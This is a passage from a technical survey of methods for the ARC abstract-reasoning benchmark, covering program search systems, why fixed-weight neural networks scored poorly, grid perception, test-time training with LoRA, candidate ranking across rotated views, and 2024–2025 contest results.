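Xu, Khalil and Sanner's system ARGA (Abstract Reasoning with Graph Abstractions) works on objects instead of cells. It turns each grid into a graph whose nodes are objects, such as groups of connected cells of one colour, and whose links record how the objects relate. Each step of a program selects some objects and changes them, for example "colour the smallest object red". ARGA also derives constraints from the demonstration pairs. If no object moves in any of them, it can discard all programs that move objects. It also temporarily avoids operations that have recently given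 poor results.

ARGA did about as well as Wind's program on a small selection of tasks about objects, but it solved only 49 training tasks and 10 evaluation tasks on the full public sets. *NSA* attributes part of this limitation to ARGA's small number of basic transformations. Xu, Khalil and Sanner had to limit that number to keep the search manageable. ARGA examined fewer programs as a result, but those programs left out many of the rules it needed.

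Ferré changed how a program decides which candidates to pursue. The method uses the *minimum description length* principle, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it. That description consists of the explanation and any details it leaves open. In the border puzzle, the three demonstration outputs have a total of 57 cells, and listing all their colours takes about 189 bits. If the border rule takes 40 bits to state and leaves nothing open, it shortens the description by about 149 bits.

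Ferré's program describes the grids with templates. It starts with a nearly empty template and, at each step, makes the change that shortens the total description most. It might add an object to the template, or replace an unexplained colour in the output with "same colour as the object in the input". It stops when no change makes the description shorter. This avoids trying every combination, but the program can miss a rule if the first half doesn't shorten the description without the second. A later version scored 7% in the 2024 contest.

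A short description isn't always correct, either. If each edge check lengthens the border program, minimum description length would favor the faulty version that lacks two of those checks.

### Learning new operations

A third approach is to let the system extend its own language. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues developed for other kinds of programming problem, repeats a cycle of three phases:

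1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, trying the most probable ones first.
2. It looks for parts that several of the successful programs share, and turns them into new operations. A rule that once took six steps may now take two.
3. It invents practice tasks by running random programs on ARC grids, and trains a small neural network to guess from a task which operations its program uses. The next search tries those operations first.

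Simon Alford and colleagues first tried DreamCoder on ARC in 2021. They chose 36 training tasks about symmetry and simple geometry, and gave DreamCoder five basic operations. It solved some of the tasks and created useful new operations, but they didn't use its neural network to guide the search.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee added the network and wrote a larger language with 77 operations, many of them adapted from Wind's. The language had no operation for finding an object's outline, so in one case DreamCoder drew a border around the object, then a border around that border, and kept only the cells that overlapped with the original object. This left the object's outermost cells, because the inner side of the second border falls on them.

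The researchers gave the system an hour of processor time for each task, and it tried 3.1 billion programs in all. They also ran the older systems under the same rules, with three guesses per task.

| System | Training tasks solved (of 400) | Evaluation tasks solved (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Wind's program | 209 | 160 |
| DreamCoder, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee | 70 | 18 |
| ARGA | 49 | 10 |
| DreamCoder, Alford and colleagues | 23 | 2 |

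DreamCoder found programs that fit every demonstration pair in 98 tasks, but its answers to 10 of those tasks were wrong.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee also switched off parts of the system to see what each contributed. The neural network almost doubled the number of tasks solved in a fixed time and cut the number of programs the search had to try before finding a solution to about a tenth. Learning new operations, the idea that made DreamCoder distinctive, helped only a little. They suggest this is because their language already contained most of the useful operations. Sometimes the new operations made the results worse, because the search treated them as simple and used them where a plainer program would have worked. The programs grew longer, and more of them failed on the test input.

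On the training set, the learned system solved only four tasks that Wind's program couldn't, which isn't surprising given how much the two languages had in common. The operations in Wind's program came partly from tasks like those in the evaluation set, which makes its lead there less impressive, but the lead is far too large for this to explain all of it.

### The 49% and 40% results

The winning program in 2020 solved 20% of the private tasks, but other entries solved some that it missed. ARC Prize later found that the 2020 entries had together solved 49% of the private tasks, all using some form of brute-force program search.

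No one could have submitted that combination, because the rules allowed only three guesses and no one knew which team's answer was right for each task. Actual combinations solved fewer tasks. Phil Dhingra joined the first- and third-placed programs and solved 29 of the 100 hidden tasks. Ensembles by Mehran Kazeminia and by Hodel each solved 31.

The 49% may also overstate how well the method works. Almost a thousand participants could each submit three times a day for three months, and *Formal Fields* (2020), a competitor's account, concludes that by the end the tasks "were not really unseen". Some teams will have solved a task by luck or by tuning their programs to the score, and every such success counts towards the 49%, while failed attempts don't lower it. Brute-force search also wasn't the only method in use. Vladimir Golubev, who came third, also trained small decision trees to work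 out where to crop a grid, and these solved 7% of the private tasks. Still, luck probably doesn't account for most of the difference between 20% and 49%. ARC Prize took the figure as a sign that brute force could solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which influenced the design of ARC-AGI-2.

In 2024, a single search-based entry by Agnis Liukis scored 40%, double Wind's 20% on the same 100 tasks and tied with that year's second-placed entry. Liukis, who competed as "alijs", had already been among the leading contestants in 2020 with the same general approach.

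It is less clear how much of the improvement would carry over to new puzzles, because people had by then made about 10,000 submissions against those 100 tasks, and ARC Prize itself warned of overfitting. The result also came four years after the first contest, and people spent most of that time improving the operations and the selection. The result is therefore a sign of progress in solving ARC, but only weak evidence of progress towards a machine that learns efficiently.

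### AlexNot

ARC-AGI-2 was meant to exclude puzzles that brute-force search could solve. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), tested how well a program without a neural network could do on it. Their system, AlexNot, uses *evolutionary search*, which maintains a collection of candidate programs, makes changed copies of them, and keeps the ones that score best.

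AlexNot scores a program by how well it compresses the data, as Ferré's method does. Both the program's complexity and its errors worsen the score, so a program can get credit for being partly right. In the border puzzle, a program that returns the input unchanged gets 29 cells of the demonstration outputs wrong, while one that colours only the cells to the left and right of each coloured cell gets 22 wrong. Both fail an exact check, but the second gets a better compression score if its extra code adds less to the description length than fixing the seven cells saves, and the search can then build on that program.

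Random changes would still waste most of the effort, so Case and Danger wrote pattern-matchers based on core knowledge to guide the search towards promising programs. AlexNot also keeps many explanations instead of only the best one, and estimates the probability of each possible answer. People can read all of its reasoning, because every candidate is an ordinary program.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, equivalent to 16 of 120 tasks. Each task took about 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. The top three entries in the 2025 contest scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64% on the private set, so AlexNot was roughly level with third place. Those entries had about $50 of computing time for 240 tasks, or 21 cents per task, about 6,000 times as much as AlexNot used. The comparison favours AlexNot a little, since its developers could look at the public tasks.

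The result on hidden tasks is therefore more informative. AlexNot finishes all 240 tasks in less than five minutes on the contest computer, which leaves almost all of the twelve hours for another system. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the 2025 winner, which retrains a neural network on the puzzles. The combined system scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, 7.5 percentage points more than NVARC's 24.03%. The leaderboard shows semi-private scores and NVARC's score is a private one, so the real gain could be smaller or larger. Still, the result suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that the network misses.

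Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept for supplementing neural networks with readable programs that take little compute to run. They don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. By the end of 2026, AlexNot's score was far below the 87.22% that Frieder (2026) reported on the same leaderboard in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. The higher-scoring system also writes programs and tests them on the demonstration pairs, but a large language model decides which programs to try.

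## Why networks with fixed weights failed

By 2020 neural networks had overtaken other methods in image recognition, translation and many games, but on ARC-AGI-1 they did far worse than search programs. No entry that relied on deep learning (many-layered neural networks) scored above 1% in that year's contest. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 0%.

The usual method was transduction with weights that stayed fixed after training. The network turns each token of the task into a list of numbers and passes the lists through its layers, which add information from other tokens to each list. Each pass through the layers, called a *forward pass*, produces one token of the answer. A 5-by-5 answer takes about 30 forward passes, one for each cell and line break. Anything the network infers about the task's rule is stored only in these temporary numbers, which are discarded before the next task. ARC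 Prize compares training to fitting a curve through known inputs and outputs, and a forward pass to reading an approximate answer off that curve.

Larger networks did better, but not by much. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives these scores from 2024, with Wind's search program for comparison:

| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| Wind's program (2020) | 39% | 17% |
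| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 8% | 4.5% |

The public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones, so leaked solutions are probably not the only reason the language models did better on them.

ARC Prize also reported that no transduction system with fixed weights had scored above 11% by the end of 2024, which seems to conflict with Claude's 14%. The 11% most likely refers to the private set, on which commercial models such as Claude had no score. The difference of three tasks in a hundred could also easily be due to chance.

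### Reusing old rules

ARC Prize thought these networks failed because they could not adapt. Its *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) argued that a model that answers in a single run can only reapply programs it memorized in training. On this view, a network could solve the border puzzle only if it had already learned something like "draw a border", because it could not put the rule together on the spot.

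Cole and Osman (2025) provide the best test of this in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*. They trained versions of LongT5, an open language model, on ARC-style puzzles and ran each version on the private set in three ways. In the first, the network answered directly. In the second, it answered several rotated and reflected copies of each task, and a program undid the rotations and reflections and chose the most common answer. In the third, they also trained the network briefly on each task's demonstration pairs, which changed its weights.

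| Network | Fixed weights | Fixed weights, with voting | Updated weights, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, about 10% of the training data | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Base, all the training data | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Large, about 10% of the training data | 10% | 18% | 26% |

Updating the weights tripled the base network's score, which is strong evidence that fixed weights limited its performance. It is weaker evidence that the network lacked the right rules because, as Cole and Osman note, a network may find the correct rule and still get a cell or two wrong, and the extra training also helps with those errors. The large network's 18% suggests that ARC Prize's 11% limit applied only to systems that didn't vote.

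Networks with fixed weights could pick up some patterns from the demonstration pairs alone. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) tested text-davinci-003, a successor to GPT-3, on 800 public tasks, and it solved 85. They then replaced the ten digits with random tokens, so that every 8 became "falls", for example. The model still solved about 44 tasks, averaged over five sets of tokens.

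The model can't have memorized the answers in that form, so it must have worked out from the demonstrations how the symbols moved. But it may still have been applying familiar rules to unfamiliar symbols, which is compatible with ARC Prize's argument. The score could have halved because the model had memorized some of the original answers, or because models handle digits better than random words.

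### ConceptARC

A system that solves one puzzle about counting may not be able to count in general. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, therefore built a set of tasks around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "extend to boundary". They wrote ten tasks by hand for each concept, with three test inputs per task, or 480 in all. They made the tasks within each group look different and kept them easier than Chollet's. They also wrote 48 "minimal" tasks, the simplest they could think of, to check that human participants were paying attention.

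The 415 people in the final sample averaged 91%, with three guesses per test input. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored at most 25%. GPT-4's prompt contained little more than the grids, so *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) repeated the test with detailed instructions and a solved example. It also tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on the minimal tasks.

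| Solver | 480 test inputs | 48 minimal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 95% |
| Wind's program | 52% | 81% |
| GPT-4, grids as text | 33% | 65–69% |
| GPT-4V, grids as images | not tested | 23–25% |

People scored at least 83% on every concept, while GPT-4's scores ranged from 13% on "extract objects" to about 60% on "top and bottom". Moskvichev and colleagues had concluded from similar results that the machines lacked the abstractions ARC is meant to test.

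Another possibility is that GPT-4 had trouble perceiving the grids, since it got rows of digits while people saw coloured pictures. GPT-4V, which was given images, did much worse, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. GPT-4V couldn't reliably copy a grid out of an image, and the researchers had to accept its answers in words. The experiment therefore can't show how well GPT-4 would reason about grids it perceived correctly.

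### Grids as text

Writing a grid as text keeps neighbours in a row together but separates neighbours in a column. If each cell and each line break takes one token, the cell directly below another comes 6 tokens later in pair 1 of the border puzzle, 5 in pair 2 and 8 in pair 3, because the grids have different widths. In a grid 30 cells wide, it comes 31 tokens later. The network has to account for these different distances before it can recognize a vertical line.

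Splitting text into tokens can add to the problem by hiding individual cells. For example, a row written as 8686, with no spaces, may become two tokens of 86. Mirchandani and colleagues blamed this for the near-zero scores many language models had earned on an earlier version of the ARC tasks.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, measured the effect of columns directly by making a horizontal and a vertical version of each of three kinds of simple task, identical except for a quarter turn. They then replaced the grid with a list of its objects, produced with ARGA, the object-based search program. The table shows how many of 50 tasks GPT-4 solved.

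| Kind of task | Grid, horizontal | Grid, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

Rotating a task by a quarter turn doesn't make its rule any harder, so GPT-4's failures on the vertical versions must come from the way text presents the grid. The researchers also wrote 1D-ARC, a set of tasks whose grids have a single row. Even without columns to follow, GPT-4 solved only 12 of 50 tasks that required moving a block three cells. It solved 49 of them when given lists of the objects in each grid.

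Object lists also helped on real ARC tasks. On 50 easy tasks that ARGA had already solved, they raised GPT-4's correct answers from 13 to 23. Its explanations were right for only 3 of the 13 tasks it solved without the lists, but for 20 of the 23 it solved with them. However, the lists contained a hint, because ARGA can group cells into objects in several ways and the researchers used the grouping it selected as best for solving each task. On all 400 training tasks, the lists raised the number GPT-4 solved only from 81 to 97. Better lists might have helped more, since ARGA's groupings suit a limited range of tasks, but these results fall far short of showing that perception was the whole problem.

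Grid size gives further evidence. *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, 2024) showed that language models did worse as grids got larger, while people's success rates hardly depended on size. Bober-Irizar then doubled every row and column in 39 tasks that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved. The rules were essentially the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Some of that loss is due to chance, because o1-mini doesn't give the same answer every time. But it had solved 39 of 57 tasks on a second try, so chance alone would probably explain losing at most about a third of the tasks, and it lost about four-fifths.

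Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, made the strongest claim that the failures come from perception. They used Mini-ARC, a set of 5-by-5 puzzles, and had GPT-4o describe each image separately before it tried to find the rule. Because each description covered only one image, it couldn't hint at what changes between input and output, as Xu and colleagues' lists could. GPT-4o's score rose from 8% to 20%. They also read its reasoning on 50 tasks and traced 39 of its 44 failures to misperceived grids.

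That count probably exaggerates the role of perception, because each failure was classified by its earliest mistake. If a model misread a grid and would also have missed the rule, the failure counted only as a misreading. When the descriptions removed some perception errors, failures to find or apply the rule rose from 5 to 13, and GPT-4o still failed four tasks in five.

### Too few examples

Neural networks usually need many examples to learn a rule, but an ARC task typically provides only three. Xu and colleagues found weak evidence that this shortage mattered. GPT-4 was more likely to solve tasks whose demonstration grids contained more coloured cells, perhaps because those grids gave it more information to learn from.

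Other results suggest that three pairs were often enough. Cole and Osman tripled their network's score by updating its weights on only the pairs in each task and altered copies of them, which added no new information about the rule. Bober-Irizar's enlarged tasks had as many demonstration pairs as the originals, so a lack of examples can't explain why o1-mini failed them.

Too little training on other puzzles may have mattered more. Cole and Osman's base network had about ten times as much puzzle training as their large one. It scored lower than the large network when the weights were fixed, but much higher once they could change. Cole and Osman concluded that extensive training on puzzles was indispensable, because it gives a network basic skills such as checking a possible rule against every example pair. The comparison is a little uncertain, since the two networks also differed in size.

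### One wrong cell

Exact scoring puts networks that write an answer one token at a time at a disadvantage. Cole and Osman warn that one wrong token can spoil the rest of the grid, because each new token depends on those already written. They reduced the risk by keeping several partial answers and dropping the least probable ones as the network wrote.

Voting also raised the base network's score from 5% to 13% without changing its weights. Since a grid can be wrong in many ways, the right answer tends to recur more often than any particular wrong one. But rotating a task also turns its columns into rows, so some of the gain may come from easier perception. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee found that trying altered versions of a task could at least double a language model's score.

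Slips in applying a correct rule were probably a smaller problem than perception or finding the rule. In the ConceptARC study, people's wrong answers were often near misses that showed they had clearly understood the idea, while GPT-4's were harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues attributed only one of GPT-4o's 44 failures to applying a correct rule badly, but they used 5-by-5 grids, where slips are less likely than on large ones.

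### Later results

OpenAI's o3 showed that a network can adapt to a new task without changing its weights, as long as it can do enough work on the task first. It scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within the usual spending limit, and ARC Prize credited it in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* with an ability to adapt that no earlier GPT model had shown. Its weights stay fixed during a task, but it writes out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize had suggested a few months earlier that such reasoning lets a model combine pieces of programs it already knows. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way, scored far below reasoning models on ConceptARC in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025).

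The perception explanation has held up better. Even o3 did worse than people on the largest grids, and in several tasks its answers seemed to follow the right rule but skipped a row or had the wrong size. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated the grids as pictures and reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with a network trained only on ARC data. The conference version, *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026), calls it crucial to build in assumptions about two-dimensional space, such as that a shape stays the same when it moves. Their network also updated its weights for each task, so its score supports both explanations.

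*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) kept the models' weights fixed and had them attempt each task through text, images and code. The system scored 72.9% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, against 54.2% for the best single model. It also made as many as 29 attempts per task and used other model runs to choose among them, so the different formats account for only part of the gain. Perception remained a problem in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) traced planning failures to misread grids.

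## Retraining a network on each puzzle

In 2023 Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who compete as MindsAI, began retraining their network on each puzzle before it answered. The demonstration pairs are solved examples, so they can serve as a small training set. A program adjusts the network's weights using these pairs, runs the network on the test input, and restores the original weights before the next puzzle. This method, called *test-time training*, gave neural networks their first good scores on ARC.

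An early version won ARCathon 2023. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that MindsAI then raised its score on the private set of ARC-AGI-1 from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest, the highest of any entry. (Cole and Osman give 58% for their final version.) The team was ineligible for a prize because it chose not to publish that system, but by then many other teams had built their own versions.

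Cole and Osman give two reasons why retraining helps. First, it can correct a network that has started with the wrong rule. Suppose a task's rule is to pick the colour of the line that crosses no other line, and in the first examples this is also the thinnest line. A network that has started by selecting for thinness will process the remaining grids the same way and may miss the crossings altogether. Retraining on a pair where the two rules give different answers produces an error, and correcting the error changes how the network processes the grids from the start. Second, practice on the same rule reduces slips of a cell or two.

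### The method step by step

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, published a complete version of the method. It has six steps, of which only the first takes place before the test:

1. Fine-tune a general language model on many artificial tasks that resemble ARC. The final system used Llama 3, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights.
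2. When a new task arrives, hold out one demonstration pair and treat it as the test. The other pairs become the examples. Repeat this for each pair.
3. Make altered copies of these small problems by rotating, reflecting, recolouring or enlarging the grids and by reordering the examples.
4. Train a small set of added weights on the copies, for this task only.
5. Have the model answer the real test input several times, each time with the whole task rotated or reflected in a different way.
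6. Undo the rotations and reflections, and submit the two most common answers.

Holding out each of a task's three demonstration pairs in turn gives three small problems. A square has eight symmetries (four rotations, each with or without a reflection), which makes 3 × 8 = 24 problems. The two remaining examples can come in either order, which makes 48. Recolouring adds far more, because even with black fixed, the other nine colours can be rearranged in 362,880 ways. Akyürek and colleagues capped the number at 250 problems per task.

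The copies can include cases that the original pairs don't. In the border puzzle, only pair 2 has a coloured cell at the edge of the grid, and it is the right-hand edge. Rotated copies of that pair have the cell at the top, left and bottom edges. They would therefore train a network on the left and top edges, for which the faulty border program described earlier had no checks. None of the copies has a coloured cell in a corner, so the network would still have to work out how to handle the test input's corner from what it had learned about edges.

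Rotation changes some rules. If objects in a task fall to the bottom of the grid, they move sideways in a copy turned by 90 degrees. This does no harm, because the program turns every pair in the copy the same way, so the examples still show which direction the objects move.

The added weights in step 4 use a technique called *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers. One such table, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which is about 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin tables to it:

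```
W_new = W + B × A        B: 4,096 rows × 128 columns
                         A: 128 rows × 4,096 columns
```

Training changes only B and A, which together have about 1 million numbers, a sixteenth as many as W. This saves memory, and the program can delete B and A at the end of the task. Cole and Osman instead updated all the weights, mainly because doing so was simple and reliable.

For the voting in step 6, Akyürek and colleagues first pick the three most common answers within each kind of rotation or reflection, then hold a second vote among these. This did better than a single vote over all the answers, and nearly as well as picking the right answer every time the model had produced it.

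### What each part contributes

Akyürek and colleagues tested the parts on 80 public evaluation tasks with a smaller model of 1 billion weights. Retraining raised the number it solved about sixfold, to 29. (The paper gives this as 29%, but its other figures show that it is a count.)

| Version | Tasks solved (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Practice only on the held-out output, not on the examples' outputs | 26 |
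| One set of added weights shared by all tasks | 22 |
| Each pair as a separate exercise, without the other pairs as examples | 18 |
| No rotated, reflected or recoloured copies | 13 |
| No retraining | about 5 |

Altered copies mattered most, but the format of the practice problems also made a large difference. This suggests that retraining works better when it helps the model use examples than when it only trains the model on the pairs. Sharing the added weights across tasks probably hurt because all ARC tasks look alike to the model but follow different rules, so training on one task interferes with another.

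On all 400 public evaluation tasks, the 8-billion-weight model scored 18.3% without retraining and 47.1% with retraining and voting. Akyürek and colleagues reached 53.0% by applying the same procedure to a model prepared by Wen-Ding Li and colleagues, and 61.9% by combining it with a second model that writes programs.

That combination scored 47.5% on the semi-private tasks, about 14 points below its score on the public ones. ARC Prize normally accepts a gap of up to ten points. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the semi-private tasks differ more from the training data. They also acknowledge that they had tuned settings on 80 of the public tasks and that Llama's original training data might have included the public tasks. The semi-private score is the safer measure of what the method could do.

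### The ARChitects' search and ranking

Daniel Franzen, Jan Disselhoff and David Hartmann, competing as the ARChitects, won the 2024 contest with 53.5% on the private set. They also retrained a model with LoRA on each task, but they found a better way to produce candidate answers and choose among them, which *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes in detail.

The ARChitects' program uses *depth-first search* to try several likely tokens, whereas an ordinary program picks one and moves on. Suppose the model gives a cell a 70% chance of being green and a 25% chance of being black. The program assumes green and continues to the end of the grid, then comes back and tries black. It multiplies the probabilities along each path and abandons a path once the product falls below a threshold (9% in the main experiments). Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 100%, a 9% threshold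 means the search can return at most 11 complete grids for one view of the task.

The program repeats the search on 16 rotated, reflected and recoloured views of the task and collects all the candidates. This took about nine and a half hours on one graphics card for the 400 public evaluation tasks. The candidates included the right answer for 76.0% of the tasks. Drawing four random answers per view raised this slightly, to 77.3%, but took about 40 hours and produced nearly twice as many candidates.

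To choose between candidates, the program has the model calculate how probable each one is in each of 16 further views, then multiplies the results. The invented figures below illustrate this with two candidates and three views.

| Candidate | Original | Rotated | Reflected | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.0060 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.0225 |

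A has the higher average, and it would win a vote because it is ahead in two of the three views. But the program ranks B first because B's product is almost four times as large. A single very low probability makes a candidate's whole product small, even when its other probabilities are high.

This makes sense because a model that gets an early cell wrong continues from the mistake, often with high confidence. Rotating the grid changes which cells come first, so a wrong answer that looks likely in one orientation may look very unlikely in another. The right answer should be reasonably likely in all of them.

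Franzen and colleagues support the method with a known theorem about multiplied probabilities. For a task with only one right answer s, it comes down to this:

```
P_combined(s) = [ P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × Pₘ(s) ]^(1/m) / Z,     where Z ≤ 1
```

P₁ to Pₘ are an answer's probabilities in the m views. Z is the sum of the geometric means of these probabilities for all possible answers. It is at most 1 and gets smaller as the views disagree more, so the combined probability of the right answer is never lower than the geometric mean of its probabilities in the separate views. If B is right and the products for all candidates other than A and B are negligible, B's geometric mean is 0.28 and A's is 0.18, so Z is 0.46 and B's combined probability is 61%. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the right answer comes first, and combining the views can't correct a mistake that they all favour.

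Multiplying the probabilities across views worked best, ranking the right answer in the top two for 71.6% of the tasks. With the same candidates, ranking by the lowest probability in any view gave 68.8%, by the average 66.6%, and by the highest 63.5%.

The next table adds the parts one at a time, for two models on the public evaluation set.

| Version | Llama, 3 billion weights | NeMo-Minitron, 8 billion weights |
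|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| + retraining on each task | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| + 16 views, most probable answers chosen | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| + ranking by product | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| + depth-first search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

Retraining gave the largest single gain, but for the larger model the other three steps together added just as much. Improving the search further added little. With a threshold of 0.5% instead of 9%, the right answer was among the candidates for 83.5% of the tasks, but the score rose only to 71.8%, because the program now had to pick from about 85 candidates per task.

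The whole process cost about two cents per task. The 71.6% was scored on public tasks, so the ARChitects' 53.5% on the private set is the better guide to performance on unfamiliar puzzles.

### Generated training tasks

All these systems depended on far more ARC-like training data than the 400 public training tasks provided. Much of it came from Re-ARC, by Michael Hodel, who had also written the best-known language for ARC and joined MindsAI for the 2024 contest. Re-ARC has a program for each of the 400 training tasks that produces any number of new examples of that task's rule, but it adds no new rules. For the border puzzle, such a program would scatter coloured cells over grids of random size and draw the borders.

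Li and colleagues also produced new rules by giving a language model a set of example programs and having it write more programs that generate puzzles. Chollet and colleagues put the resulting collection at 400,000 tasks. Li and colleagues used it to train both a model that predicts grids directly and the program-writing model mentioned above.

When a training set adds new rules and not just new grids, one of its 400,000 tasks may happen to use the same idea as a hidden task. Franzen and colleagues call this "conceptual leakage" and trained only on Re-ARC to limit it. Their high score shows that a system could do well on ARC-AGI-1 without hundreds of thousands of new rules.

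It is less clear how much the new rules help. Akyürek and colleagues gained about six points by switching to Li and colleagues' model, but that model may also have differed from their own in other ways. They had also used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write 6,426 puzzle generators. To their surprise, their model did better after retraining when they left the generated puzzles out of its preparation. This may be partly because some of those puzzles had no simple rule that they could find.

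Cole and Osman used a wider mixture of training data, including computer code, ordinary language exercises, puzzles built from mathematical equations, and puzzles about repairing damaged patterns. They noticed that when the examples in a generated puzzle didn't fully determine its rule, the network tended to memorize one interpretation, so they gave their puzzles more examples than necessary.

### The 2024 and 2025 contests

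The top three entries in 2025 also used test-time training, but that year's benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, was harder and scores were much lower. The table lists the prizewinners' private scores in both years. It omits MindsAI's 55.5% from 2024 because the team didn't publish its system.

| Place | 2024 (ARC-AGI-1) | Score | 2025 (ARC-AGI-2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the ARChitects | 53.5% | NVARC | 24.03% |
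| 2 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | the ARChitects | 16.53% |
| 3 | alijs | 40% | MindsAI | 12.64% |
| 4 | William Wu | 37% | Lonnie | 6.67% |
| 5 | PoohAI | 37% | Guillermo Barbadillo | 6.53% |

NVARC was a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. According to NVIDIA, models that write out long reasoning were too slow for the contest computer. The team therefore used larger models beforehand to create a varied collection of puzzles, then trained a small model on them. Nguyen and Trinh report that the collection had 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic, and that the team made 3.26 million training examples from it.

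During the test, NVARC followed the ARChitects' 2024 design. For each task, it trained new LoRA weights on 128 altered copies and searched for answers in 16 views. It then ranked the answers by how many searches had found each one and how probable each was in eight more views. ARC Prize (2025) reports that the winning entry also included parts based on TRM, a very small network.

When Nguyen and Trinh ran the published NVARC model on the semi-private tasks, it averaged 28.96%. Without retraining on each puzzle and without the search, it scored 10.42%, even though a much larger model helped choose the answers. The experiment removed both at once, so it doesn't show how much of the loss was due to each.

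The ARChitects replaced their model with a *masked-diffusion* model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so it can start with a blank grid and fill in the cells in any order. Theirs also took account of the grid's two dimensions and revised its answers repeatedly. Being able to correct early mistakes addressed the weakness that had made ranking across views so useful. ARC Prize reports that the new system improved substantially on the team's 2024 one.

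MindsAI kept its established approach and added new training techniques. One of them, tokenizer dropout, randomly varies how the tokenizer splits text into tokens so that the network doesn't depend on one way of splitting it.

NVARC won with the older design and more training puzzles, ahead of a team that had rebuilt its model. This suggests that the extra puzzles mattered more than the type of model, but the entries differed in too many other ways to be sure.

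### Adjusting a vector instead of the weights

Clément Bonnet and Matthew Macfarlane developed a variant called latent program search, which leaves the network's weights unchanged. Their system represents a task's rule as a *vector*, a list of numbers. One part of the network turns the demonstration pairs into a first guess at this vector. Another part produces an output grid from the vector and an input grid. The system then adjusts the vector until the network reproduces the demonstration outputs as well as possible, and applies the improved vector to the test input.

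A vector has far fewer numbers to adjust than a set of LoRA weights. But it can only select from rules the network can already carry out, whereas new weights can change what the network does.

*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) describes Embed-TTT, a system that can train a single vector for each task. Training only this vector solved a significant fraction of the tasks, and training the rest of the network as well brought a moderate but consistent improvement.

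### Where the method breaks down

Retraining takes a lot of computing time because the system must repeat it for every task. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck measured how much additional retraining improves scores, using two small networks on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They compared about 5,100 practice presentations per demonstration pair with about 100,100. The larger number gave a better score in all 20 comparisons, with a median gain of about six points for one network and five for the other. It also took more than ten times as long. For the larger network, the time per task rose from two or three minutes to about half an hour on an Nvidia A100, a powerful graphics card.

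The 2025 contest allowed 12 hours on four weaker cards for 240 tasks, which is 12 minutes of one card per task. Nguyen and Trinh report that NVARC's procedure takes 9 to 23 minutes on these cards, so there was little time for more training. Commercial services face a different difficulty, because they normally run many customers' requests through the same weights, while test-time training needs a separate set for each problem. Chollet and colleagues expected test-time training to take a couple of years to reach commercial products, for reasons like this.

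Training on more generated puzzles doesn't necessarily help. Nguyen and Trinh built 95,993 tasks from 12,000 rules, and checked automatically that the rules behaved differently and that each task's pairs ruled out the most similar alternatives. When they trained NVARC's model further on both these and real tasks, it scored 28.61%, no better than the original model. Further training on real ARC tasks alone gave an average score of 31.72%.

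The problem is clearer in another of their experiments, in which they trained the model on 36,000 tasks generated from 72 rules, along with some real ARC tasks. Its accuracy on new tasks from those rules rose from 6% to 62%, but on a sample of 47 real ARC tasks, its correct answers went from 9 to 8. NVARC's own synthetic puzzles may well have been more useful, since they made up most of the original model's training data.

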